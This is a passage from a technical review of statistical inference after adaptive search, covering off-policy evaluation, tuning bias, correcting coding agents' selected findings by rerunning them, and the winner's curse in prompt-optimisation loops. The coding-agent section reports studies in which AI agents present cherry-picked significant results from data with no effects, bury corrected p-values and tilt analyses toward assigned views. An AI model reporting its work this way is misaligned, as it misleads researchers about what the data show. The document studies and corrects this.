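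Finally, the betting sequence assumes that the candidate's value is constant. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the value changed abruptly at record 1,000, and the sequence then failed to cover it. They give a second sequence that covers the candidate's average value so far, however the value changes, as long as the site's earlier choices don't affect later visitors. That average can hide a recent decline. If the click rate is 8% for 9,000 visitors and then 2% for 1,000, the average is still 7.4%.

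### Candidates written after reading the log

A confidence sequence is valid at every moment for one policy, but the martingale argument behind it does not provide a bound that holds for whichever policy an adaptive search finds.

Suppose 1,000 visitors each saw article A or B with probability one half, and 100 of them clicked. Both articles have a click rate of 10%, so every policy has a true value of 10%. A search with access to the log can produce a policy that identifies each recorded visitor and shows her the same article again if she clicked and the other one if she didn't. All 100 matching events are clicks, so the replay method gives a click rate of 100%. Importance weighting gives 20%, because each of the 100 clicks counts twice. With a constant stake of about 0.53, the wealth against $v=0.10$ is about 900 million, far above the threshold of 20.

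A careful analyst would suspect a problem because the average weight in this log is only 0.2, when it should be close to 1. But the search could also match 400 of the 900 visitors who didn't click. The average weight would then be exactly 1, and the estimate would still be 20%.

This is the same failure as in the coin search. The derivation above assumes $\pi$ is fixed before visitor $t$ arrives, but this policy depends on her click.

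If a search proposes a policy after reading the first $s$ events, the analyst can start a new game at that point:

$$K_{s,t}(v)=\prod_{i=s+1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(w_ir_i-v)\bigr).$$

Given the first $s$ events, the policy is fixed, so every later term has the right mean. This holds even if the site's own rule learned from the same events, because its probabilities still cancel. But the game for a new candidate must start with a wealth of 1, because wealth from an earlier candidate's game is evidence about that candidate only. Each new candidate also needs its own share of the total allowed error probability, as in SGM.

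Alternatively, the analyst can use the whole log if her bound covers every policy the search could have proposed. Suppose each policy assigns one of two articles to each of ten groups of visitors. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ such policies, so the union bound raises the threshold from 20 to 20,480. Since wealth grows roughly exponentially, reaching the higher threshold takes about 3.3 times as much data as testing one policy fixed in advance.

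The better option depends on how much of the log the search has already used. If the search produces a policy after 100,000 visitors, the bound for the whole class can use all of their data immediately, while the new game has no data yet. If evidence accumulates at a steady rate, the new game becomes more sensitive after about 43,000 further visitors. If policies can choose an action separately for each of 1,000 visitors, the class has $2^{1000}$ members and only the new game is practical.

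### Tuning on an unbiased estimate

Saito and Nomura (2024) show in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning* that ordinary tuning causes the same kind of damage. They trained policies on 1,000 simulated records with ten possible actions and used 1,000 other records to choose among settings, such as model type and how much the policy randomises. A standard search program tried 1,000 settings, starting from the policy that had produced the log, and kept the setting with the highest importance-weighted estimate.

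Estimated performance rose in every experiment. True performance improved clearly when the logging policy was uniformly random, but hardly at all when it was moderately good. When the logging policy was close to the best possible, the search replaced it with a much worse one, even though estimated performance rose substantially.

The estimate is unbiased for each setting, but not for the winner. Let $\hat V(\theta)$ be the estimate for setting $\theta$ and $V(\theta)$ its true value. If $\theta^*$ is the truly best setting and $\hat\theta$ the one with the highest estimate, then

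$$E[\hat V(\hat\theta)]\;\ge\;V(\theta^*)\;\ge\;E[V(\hat\theta)].$$

The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for $\theta^*$, which is correct on average, and the winner's true value can't exceed that of $\theta^*$.

Importance weights make the gap larger. If the site showed an article with probability 1% and the visitor clicked, the click adds $100/1{,}000$, or ten percentage points, to the estimate of every policy that would certainly have shown her that article. A search that is good at raising the estimate will find such policies. In the experiment with the near-optimal logging policy, the adaptive search reached higher estimates than random search but ended with a worse policy.

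Saito and Nomura make two changes to reduce the damage. They rank settings by a lower bound instead of the estimate, and they mix each policy with the logging policy when the logging policy seems hard to beat. With a near-optimal logging policy, the first change improved the final result by 1.6% and the second by 23.6%. Neither gives a certificate, because the lower bound is computed as if each setting were the only one tested, while the search compares 1,000 settings on the same records.

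### What a fixed class allows

Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, applies the class-wide approach to a finite list of $m$ policies. Each policy gets a confidence sequence with error probability $\alpha/m$, so all of them hold at all times with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The analyst drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, she never drops the best policy.

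The number of records needed to identify a single winner is of order

$$\frac{\log m+\log\log(1/\Delta)}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best policy and the second best. A small gap is therefore much more expensive than a long list. Being able to stop early also saves data when the gap turns out to be larger than planned. In simulations with ten policies, a gap 25% larger than expected saved about 20% of the planned sample on average, and one two to three times as large saved roughly 60% to 80%.

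Molitor applied the method to an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which tested eight ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation. The experiment adjusted its treatment assignments as data came in. Each of the eight policies gave everyone the same treatment. The method eliminated video training and one set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 users, and three more policies, including no treatment, by about 13,000. It did not identify a single best policy, because three remained at the end: a reminder to think about accuracy, tips from Facebook, and a pledge. The original study had found the first two to be the most effective.

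If an analyst had noticed after 4,000 users that the pledge worked best for young people, the guarantee would not have covered a new policy that gave the pledge only to them. She could have tested that policy on later users, or included such policies from the start. Two age groups and eight treatments give 64 possible policies, and covering all of them takes roughly a third more data than covering eight.

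*Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds that hold for every policy in a class at once, without using logged probabilities. In the news site example, each combination of visitor group and article can be pictured as having a list of outcomes drawn in advance. Each time the site shows that article to someone in that group, it uses the next outcome on the list. The way the site learns can affect only how many outcomes it uses from each list. A union bound over all lists and all possible lengths therefore gives valid confidence bounds around the plain averages, even though those averages are biased. Together, the bounds on the click rates give a bound for every policy that chooses among those articles by visitor group.

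This requires few groups and enough data on each tape. With ten groups, two articles and 100,000 visitors, an article that a group has seen 5,000 times gets a Hoeffding radius of about 4.3 percentage points, which is too wide for typical click rates. Madhow and colleagues study the harder case in which each decision also affects what happens next. Covering all policies that don't randomise, instead of one policy chosen in advance, multiplies the main term of their bound by about the square root of the number of states.

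They also show that exploring well on average isn't enough. A site might toss a coin early on, then try every article often if it lands heads but never try some of them if it lands tails. The expected number of trials is then large, but half of all logs contain no data on some articles. The bound therefore has to use the actual number of trials.

### Searching on one part of the log and testing on the other

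High Confidence Policy Improvement avoids having to define a class by saving part of the log for a single final test, as in safe policy improvement. Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the log for the search and the rest for the test. A candidate passes if its lower bound is at least as high as a baseline the user chooses.

Their records are sequences of decisions, such as all the advertisements one customer saw, and the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. This makes overlap much harder to achieve. If the logging policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of ten steps, a candidate that doesn't randomise matches only one sequence in 1,024 on average, and that sequence has a weight of 1,024.

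Thomas and colleagues compare a strict bound, which cuts off large values, with two approximate ones, Student's $t$ and a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. On skewed data similar to weighted results, the strict 95% bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, so it was far too cautious. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to the intended 5%. On a standard simulated task, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict bound could certify an improvement with 900 recorded attempts.

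A second algorithm, Daedalus, repeats the procedure as new data arrive and empties the test set each time it accepts a policy. Until then, the search uses only the training data, so rejecting a candidate provides no information that could shape the next one. The guarantee applies to each round separately, so the risk adds up over a run, as it does with PACE.

For practical use, Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant that never empties the test set, and they explain why its guarantee fails after the first acceptance. The test data influence which policy the program accepts, and that policy collects the next training data. The search uses those training data to write a new candidate, which the program then tests partly on the old test data that influenced it. They expect this effect to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set. In their experiments, the variant made no false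 acceptances on two tasks and fewer than 0.6% on the third, with a limit of 5%. This was a fairly easy test because the baseline stayed at the level of the initial policy. Once the program had found a much better policy, later candidates were unlikely to fall below the baseline, regardless of the bound used.

The old test data affect the search only through the choice of which policy to run next, so the leak is limited. Counting the possible sequences of these choices, as for a reusable holdout, could make a proof possible again, but the bound would be wider.

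## Coding agents: correcting for selection by rerunning the searcher

Sealed data, limited feedback and error budgets all have to be in place before a search begins, but often they aren't. For example, a researcher may give a dataset and a question to a coding agent, a language model that can read files and write and run code. The agent opens the data, tries many analyses and reports one. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) correct the reported result afterwards. They can do this because an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its first attempt.

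They call this replaying the agent. Unlike replaying a fixed policy, it repeats the whole search on other data to see which analysis the agent picks.

### Significant findings in data without effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment programme. Each had 2,000 participants, half of them in the programme, and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked a coding agent for "one compelling, defensible finding" and told it to explore the data as it saw fit.

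The agents reported p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is at most 0.05, so a sound test of a single analysis chosen in advance would give a significant result in about 5% of these datasets.

| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Median number of tests the agent counted | Significant findings it corrected for multiple tests |
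|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 58% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 96% |

The rates, which run from 54% to 98%, are less surprising given the number of tests. Comparing each outcome at each follow-up already gives 18 tests, and if these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of datasets. The agents could also look at subgroups.

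The individual tests were sound. In a related experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' final programs on thousands of new datasets without effects, and the programs found a significant effect in 4.1% to 5.9% of them. The error came from using the same data to choose the analysis and test it.

### Why the agent's own correction fails

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for the number of tests. However, they never returned the corrected p-value as the main result, and at most a quarter of the reports gave it in the opening.

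Even a prominent correction would not have been enough. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. It is a form of the union bound, so it needs a list fixed in advance that includes every analysis the agent might report, but an agent counts only the tests it happened to run.

Suppose an agent runs independent tests one after another on data with no real effects. After each test, it multiplies the smallest p-value so far by the number of tests so far, and it stops if the result is at most 0.05. Although the agent always counts its tests correctly, it has a 23% chance of reporting a significant corrected result if it is willing to run up to 100 tests, because the number of tests it runs depends on their results.

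Gunsilius and colleagues found the same problem when GPT-6.1-Sol analysed a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage. The agent counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70 to account for them. When the researchers reran the agent on random parts of the data, the count ranged from 6 to 194. The agent chose 129 different analyses across the reruns, and between 25% and 36% of the reruns chose one that was not among the original 26. The original list was therefore too short for a valid correction, even though correcting for 26 analyses meant the finding was no longer statistically significant. Correcting for 38 would have raised the p-value to 1.

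How agents search depends on the model and the task, so it is hard to model their search and correct for it. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents views for or against immigration and found that they tended to choose analyses that supported those views. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that telling agents to look for results that fit the hypothesis had little effect. The share of significantly negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for another, with overlapping intervals.

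### The selection multiplier

Conditional selective inference requires a guarantee to hold among only those datasets that would have led to the same choice. If an agent reports a test of an effect that doesn't exist, the corrected result should be significant in at most 5% of the datasets on which the agent would have chosen that analysis. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews such methods for cases where the data determine the question.

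Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, gives a simple example. Suppose a journal publishes a result only if its p-value is at most 0.05. Readers then see only significant results, even when there is no effect. In that case, a published p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05, so dividing it by 0.05 makes it valid again. A published result should therefore count as significant at the 0.05 level only if its original p-value is at most 0.0025.

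For an agent, the multiplier follows from Bayes' rule. Fix one analysis $q$, let $p$ be its p-value on a random dataset, and let $Q$ be the analysis the agent reports there. If there is no effect and the test is exact, $P(p\le t)=t$. Therefore

$$P(p\le t\mid Q=q)=\frac{P(p\le t)\,P(Q=q\mid p\le t)}{P(Q=q)}=t\,\lambda(t),\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{P(Q=q\mid p\le t)}{P(Q=q)} .$$

The selection multiplier $\lambda(t)$ is the chance that the agent selects the analysis when its p-value is at most $t$, divided by the overall chance that it selects the analysis. If the result doesn't influence the choice, the multiplier is 1. The corrected p-value is $p\,\lambda(p)$, where $p$ is the reported p-value. When there is no effect, the corrected p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 given selection, as a p-value should be.

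If an agent always reports the smallest of $K$ independent p-values, the multiplier is close to $K$ when $t$ is small, which agrees with the Bonferroni correction. The multiplier can be much smaller if the agent chooses what to report on other grounds, or if its analyses tend to give similar results.

### Estimating the multiplier from reruns

Only two probabilities are needed. Let $a_1$ be the chance that the agent selects the analysis when its p-value is at most $t$, and $a_0$ the chance when it is above $t$. Then

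$$\lambda(t)=\frac{a_1}{t\,a_1+(1-t)\,a_0}.$$

To estimate them, Gunsilius and colleagues draw many random subsamples of the data. They run the agent's saved analysis program on each subsample and sort the subsamples into two groups: the tail, where the p-value is no higher than the original one, and the body, which contains the rest. This step is fast, because choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running it. They then run a new copy of the agent, with the original prompt, on subsamples from each group and count how often it picks the original analysis.

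In one application, GPT-6-Luna received survey data on 154,921 people in 46 countries and a request from a pro-immigration think tank for its "most compelling finding" on immigration and support for welfare. It ran the same regression on six welfare questions and reported the one about help for the unemployed, explaining that it had "the clearest negative estimate". Support for this help was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the immigrant share was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.0123).

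The reruns used subsamples of 16 countries. The agent picked the original analysis on 79 of 500 tail subsamples and 32 of 500 body subsamples, so $a_1=0.158$ and $a_0=0.064$. The overall chance of selection is

$$0.0123\times0.158+0.9877\times0.064\approx0.0652,$$

the multiplier is $0.158/0.0652\approx2.42$, and the corrected p-value is $0.0123\times2.42\approx0.030$. The weights 0.0123 and 0.9877 are the probabilities of the two groups if there were no effect. The actual shares of subsamples in each group would be wrong here, because a real effect makes low p-values more common.

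The finding remains significant, and the upper 95% limit on the p-value, which allows for the finite number of reruns, is also below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction for the six regressions would have given a p-value of 0.074.

A further test on these survey data shows how much the correction depends on the method of selection. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a list of 108 regressions and a rule for choosing one. On the full data, three rules led to the same regression, with a p-value of 0.026:

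| Rule | Selected in the tail | Selected in the body | Corrected p-value | Exact value for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report one regression named in advance | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named one if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

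The third rule needs by far the largest correction, although on the full data the search stopped at the first regression. Only the reruns show what the agent would have done if that regression had failed. Picking the most negative of the 108 estimates needs little correction, probably because the regressions are so similar that their estimates rise and fall together.

### What the correction assumes

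The researcher must write the prompt without using the data and must not revise it after seeing results. *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping* (2022), which presents an earlier method that reruns a selection algorithm, also excludes researchers' subjective choices because nobody can rerun them.

**Accurate reporting.** The saved program must run the stated test, and the agent must describe its analysis correctly. The method also requires judging whether two descriptions mean the same analysis. The agent usually does this itself, but in the minimum-wage application a stronger model did.

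**Large samples.** The proof requires independent units (such as people or whole countries). As the sample grows, the test must become exact and the subsamples must shrink to zero as a fraction of the data. The subsamples must be small because the original dataset led the agent to this analysis, so it may be unusual. Gunsilius and colleagues bound the resulting distortion, but for subsamples of a tenth of the data and an analysis that the agent picks one time in ten, their bound allows an error of 34 percentage points in a selection probability. The evidence for the method at practical sample sizes therefore comes mainly from simulations.

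When rerun, the agent must pick the original analysis often enough to count. An agent asked to "find me something interesting" could produce a different analysis every time.

**Stable selection.** The correction requires that, in large samples, the multiplier at the subsample size be at least as large as at the full size. Suppose a second outcome has a real effect that is visible with 2,000 participants but not with 200. On the full data, the agent would usually report that outcome, and would choose the original analysis only if that analysis had an extremely low p-value. On the subsamples, the second outcome no longer competes with the original analysis, so the estimated multiplier is too small however many times the agent is rerun.

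In the immigration application, the agent picked the original analysis in 13 of 20 reruns (65%) on the full data but in only 16% of reruns on tail subsamples. The agent's behaviour clearly changed with the amount of data. This doesn't contradict the assumption, which is about the multiplier rather than these rates.

Two older methods, *Inference after black box selection* (2019) and the 2022 bootstrap method, also rerun a selection algorithm on altered data, but they make the stronger assumption that the algorithm depends on the data only through a summary that the analyst specifies. A coding agent may respond to anything in its files. In early experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation didn't match the size of the subsample, and spent time trying to reconcile the two.

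### Error rates, power and reruns

On the simulated datasets without effects, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1% (five of 99). The median multiplier was 19, close to the multiplier of 20 for a journal that publishes only significant results. For 19 of the 99 analyses, no rerun picked the original analysis again, so the method had no estimate and treated the finding as not significant.

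Gunsilius and colleagues also used data from three published experiments. They shuffled the treatment assignments in two and added an imaginary treatment to the third, so that no real effects remained. The agent's rate of significant findings fell from 97.1% to 5.9% across 102 datasets.

These results come from about 100 datasets each, so they can't rule out a true error rate of around 11%. In theory, the error rate can approach 10% when the number of reruns is fixed. The test calls a finding significant if the upper 95% limit for the corrected p-value is below 0.05, and the corrected test and the limit can each add up to 5% to the error rate.

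The correction also misses some real effects. In another simulation, the programme did raise employment:

| True effect on employment | Test fixed in advance | Agent's analysis on new data | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

The percentages show how often each test was significant. A researcher who could collect a second dataset of the same size would do better to run the agent's chosen analysis on it once. The correction is useful when no more data are available. It also lets the agent use the whole dataset, whereas sample splitting would hold some back.

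The main drawback is the amount of computing required. The simulation without effects took 640 reruns per dataset, the immigration analysis took 1,000 and the minimum-wage analysis took 3,000. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the reruns between the two groups reduced the number needed by a factor of three to five. The researcher can't keep adding reruns until the upper limit falls below 0.05, because that would be optional stopping. Gunsilius and colleagues suggest confidence sequences for the two selection probabilities as a remedy.

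### The minimum-wage data

The second application uses data from a survey by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, conducted before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in 1992. Gunsilius and colleagues asked an agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify.

GPT-6-Luna estimated that the increase added 2.97 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. It picked this analysis in 12.6% of tail reruns and 7.2% of body reruns, which gives a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of 0.043. The upper limit on the corrected p-value is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails the test.

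The agents were at least twice as likely to choose a particular way of measuring employment when it gave the most significant result. Checking each final analysis would not have revealed this. Two other models reviewed the analyses from the reruns and rated 99.5% of them methodologically sound.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of reruns. It picked its original analysis about 90% of the time in both groups, so its multiplier was 1.00. It mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of reruns, so it may have been following the published study, but the multiplier was still 1.01 after Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data. The same model reported significant findings in 74% of the datasets without effects, so a multiplier estimated for one task can't be assumed to hold for another.

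### From a p-value to a bound on a policy's gain

Gunsilius and colleagues correct a test of whether an effect exists. Extending their method to a lower bound on a policy's gain is an inference from their work and Sood's, and neither paper tests the extension on policies found by a search.

The first step would be to test many possible values of the gain, not only zero. For each value $v$, let $p_v$ be the probability of an estimate at least as high as the observed one if the true gain were $v$. The lower bound is the smallest $v$ for which the corrected p-value, $p_v\lambda_v(p_v)$, is above 0.05. Sood constructs lower bounds this way when the selection rule is known. Here the multiplier $\lambda_v$ would have to be estimated from reruns, separately for each $v$, because changing $v$ moves some subsamples from one group to the other.

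Suppose an agent finds an ordering rule for the bread shop with an estimated gain of €1.00 a day over 400 days. With daily gains that vary by about €8, the standard error is €0.40. For simplicity, assume that the multiplier is the same for all $v$:

| Multiplier | Uncorrected p-value needed | 95% lower bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | €0.34 |
| 2.42 | 0.021 | €0.18 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | −€0.12 |

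The owner could adopt the rule if the agent selected as mildly as it did in the immigration application, but not if it selected as strongly as it did in the data without effects.

A harder problem is deciding when two searches have found the same policy. Two statistical analyses often match exactly, but a program that writes ordering rules may set the safety stock at 30% in one run and 31% in the next. In the coin search, even with the same 101 guessers, a rerun on a tenth of the paths would agree with each original decision to reverse or keep a guesser only about 60% of the time. The chance of matching all 101 decisions is therefore less than one in $10^{20}$, so the method would almost never produce an estimate. It would correctly fail to certify the worthless vote, but it would also fail to certify a useful policy found by an equally varied search.

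To avoid this problem, someone would have to define in advance which policies count as the same, for example by grouping rules that almost always order the same amount. The bound would then have to hold for every policy in the group. Restricting the search to a short list of policies would also help, but then a union bound over the list would be simpler and need no reruns.

The records would also have to consist of many independent paths. A tenth of InvEvolve's 100-day history is only ten days, and deliveries take five days.

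## Prompt optimisers: how large the error is in practice

Most people who run a search keep whatever scores highest on a small set of items and report that score. They don't seal data, set an error budget or rerun the searcher. Prompt optimisers, programs that search for better instructions for a language model, usually work this way. Scoring an instruction on several hundred extra items takes little compute, so researchers can measure how far the reported scores are from the true ones.

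Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, did this for models that rewrite their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model sees its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stays the same in every round, and adopts the best version if it beats the current one. They measured true performance on 600 held-out items. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

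### The best of four noisy rewrites

The winner of a noisy comparison usually owes part of its lead to luck, so its score overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. To work out its size, let $\Delta_k$ be candidate $k$'s true gain over the incumbent. The measured gain is

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+c+\eta_k ,$$

where $c$ is an error that all candidates share and $\eta_k$ is the candidate's own error. Hu and Tang assume that all these quantities are independent and normally distributed. The true gains have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the candidates' own errors have standard deviation $e$.

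The shared error doesn't affect which candidate comes first, so the winner is the one with the highest $\Delta_k+\eta_k$. These sums have standard deviation $\sigma=\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. On average, the largest of $K$ normal values lies $\kappa_K$ standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be $\sigma\kappa_K$ better than the average candidate. Real differences account for a share $s^2/\sigma^2$ of the variance, and on average for the same share of the winner's lead. The rest is luck:

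$$E\bigl[\hat\Delta_{\text{winner}}-\Delta_{\text{winner}}\bigr]=\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}\,\sigma\kappa_K=\frac{e^2\,\kappa_K}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}} .$$

This assumes that $c$ is zero on average, which is true for fresh items.

For $K=4$, $\kappa_4\approx1.03$. The approximation $\sqrt{2\log K}$ gives 1.67, far too high for so few candidates. Suppose the rewrites lower accuracy by 9 points on average, with a spread of 7 points, and each candidate's measurement error on 16 items is also 7 points. These values roughly match what Hu and Tang found for later rewrites by their smallest model on TREC. Then $\sigma\approx9.9$, and the winner leads the average candidate by about 10.2 points, half of which is luck. The winner's measured gain averages $-9+10.2=+1.2$ points, so the loop would often adopt it, even though its true gain averages $-9+5.1=-3.9$ points.

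With 256 items, each candidate's own error falls to about 1.75 points and the contribution from luck falls to 0.4 points. The winner's measured gain is then about −1.6 points on average, so the loop would usually keep the incumbent.

Harmful rewrites are common. In the runs where Hu and Tang scored every candidate on the held-out items, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent.

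### Errors that the candidates share

All four candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those items, all four look better than they are. If this shared error also has a standard deviation of 7 points, the total error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of about 9.9 points. Treating all of that as the candidates' own error would put the winner's curse at 8.3 points instead of 5.1.

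The shared error does affect whether the loop accepts the winner. Accepted rewrites come disproportionately from rounds in which the incumbent scored low by chance, so their gains are more inflated than those of winners in general. For first-round acceptances with 16 items, the model predicts an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. The predicted average would be 6.0 if the loop accepted every winner.

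That agreement holds only on average. The smallest model's first-round gains were overstated by 1.9 points on TREC, against a predicted 5.9, and by 12.9 points on Banking77, against a predicted 7.0. Each of these figures comes from only four to six acceptances.

### A lucky incumbent

When the loop reuses its selection items, an incumbent that won by luck keeps its inflated score. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% answers 12 of the 16 selection items correctly. A challenger with a true accuracy of 70% needs at least 13 correct answers to replace it, and has a 25% chance of doing so if its answers are independent of the incumbent's. If the incumbent had scored a more typical 10, the challenger would have had a 66% chance. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

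Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 items, the incumbent's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the last ten, after adjusting for how easy the items were for the starting instruction. Later acceptances overstated their gains by 5.2 points, about half what the model predicts for fresh items. One would expect this if challengers had to beat an incumbent score already inflated by luck.

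It is less clear that lock-in blocks worthwhile changes. In runs with 256 selection items, the share of rewrites that looked better than the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the last ten rounds. The share of rewrites with a positive held-out gain fell only to 16%, but most of those late gains were below 1.8 points, within the measurement error of the held-out set.

Lock-in may even protect a loop from bad rewrites. In a small experiment on TREC, Hu and Tang drew 64 new items for every round. The loop accepted 33 rewrites in three runs, compared with 16 when it reused its items, but its final held-out gain was lower (14.4 points instead of 21.3). Three runs of each kind are weak evidence, and the runs with new items also had fewer usable candidates per round. Still, the result makes sense, because new items make each comparison unbiased, but greedy acceptance subtracts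 no confidence radius, so the loop still adopts rewrites that scored better only by chance.

### The preregistered study

Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in a dated plan before the main study's first run. They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and ran each combination of model, task and acceptance rule eight times. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set changed only the evaluation. For greedy acceptance, the results were:

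| Model and task | Items | Held-out gain | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 16 | 13.7 | 17.3 |
| | 256 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 16 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| | 256 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 16 | −0.6 | 13.2 |
| | 256 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 1.5 | 19.6 |
| | 256 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77, the score in a loop with 16 items rose by an average of 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

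A larger selection set also produced better instructions on TREC, but it required 16 times as many evaluations. On GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

A one-sentence starting instruction leaves plenty of room for real gains, so Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from a competent instruction. On TREC, the average reported gain for loops with 16 items was 14.8 points, but performance actually fell by 1.5 points. With 256 items, the reported gain was 6.0 points and the actual gain was 4.6. These averages cover eight runs, four of which Hu and Tang added after seeing the results of the others.

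### GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two widely used optimisers. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions, prompts a language model to reflect on the mistakes they cause, and returns the version with the best score on a validation set. MIPROv2 first generates a list of instructions, then searches among them, using earlier validation scores to choose what to try next.

| Optimiser and task | Validation items | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
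|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Each figure averages five runs. These gains are in the validation scores that the optimisers use internally. GEPA's developers reported their own results on separate test sets.

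GEPA's smaller validation set made its reports far less accurate but didn't make its instructions detectably worse. Every GEPA run in the table had a budget of 2,250 evaluations, which produced a pool of 91 instructions with 16 validation items and nine with 256. The wider search with 16 items seems to have compensated for the noisier selection. MIPROv2 ran 24 trials with either set, and on TREC the larger set roughly doubled its real gain.

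GEPA's error was larger with smaller validation sets and larger pools, as the winner's-curse formula predicted. Where the error was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. One reason is that GEPA uses the same validation scores to build its pool and to choose from it, whereas the formula assumes that selection happens only once.

### Acceptance rules over whole runs

If so many accepted rewrites are harmful, a stricter acceptance rule should help. The preregistered study compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives. The first uses McNemar's test to compare how many items the candidate wins and loses against the incumbent, and requires significance at the 5% level. Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The Bayes gate estimates from a pilot run how good rewrites usually are, then accepts a candidate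 only if its expected true gain is positive.

A Bayes gate can require a large measured gain. If the candidates shared no error, it would accept only measured gains above $-\mu e^2/s^2$, which is 9 points for the values in the example with four candidates.

These are the totals over 32 runs for each rule, eight in each of the four settings, with 16 selection items:

| Rule | Accepted rewrites | Harmful ones | Average final gain |
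|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69 | 19 | 7.2 points |
| McNemar's test | 3 | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.6 points |
| Bayes gate | 50 | 15 | 5.0 points |

None of the alternatives beat greedy acceptance. The shortfalls of select-then-confirm and the Bayes gate could be due to chance, but McNemar's test clearly lost most of the available gain on TREC. With 16 items, a rewrite needs at least five wins and no losses to pass the test, which is a measured gain of 31 points. The first rewrite on TREC was usually a real improvement of several points, so rejecting it did more harm than accepting a few bad rewrites later.

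The stricter rules helped in single decisions on fresh items. Greedy acceptance lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayes gate raised it by 0.28, mainly by accepting far less often. This advantage disappeared over whole runs on reused items.

This result doesn't undermine the case for gates, because a high final score doesn't require every claim of improvement to be valid. An operator who only wants a good final instruction can tolerate false acceptances if they are small or later rewrites make up for them. But an operator who has to state that a new version is better before adopting it needs that claim to be reliable at that moment, and harmful rewrites scored positive 19 times under greedy acceptance.

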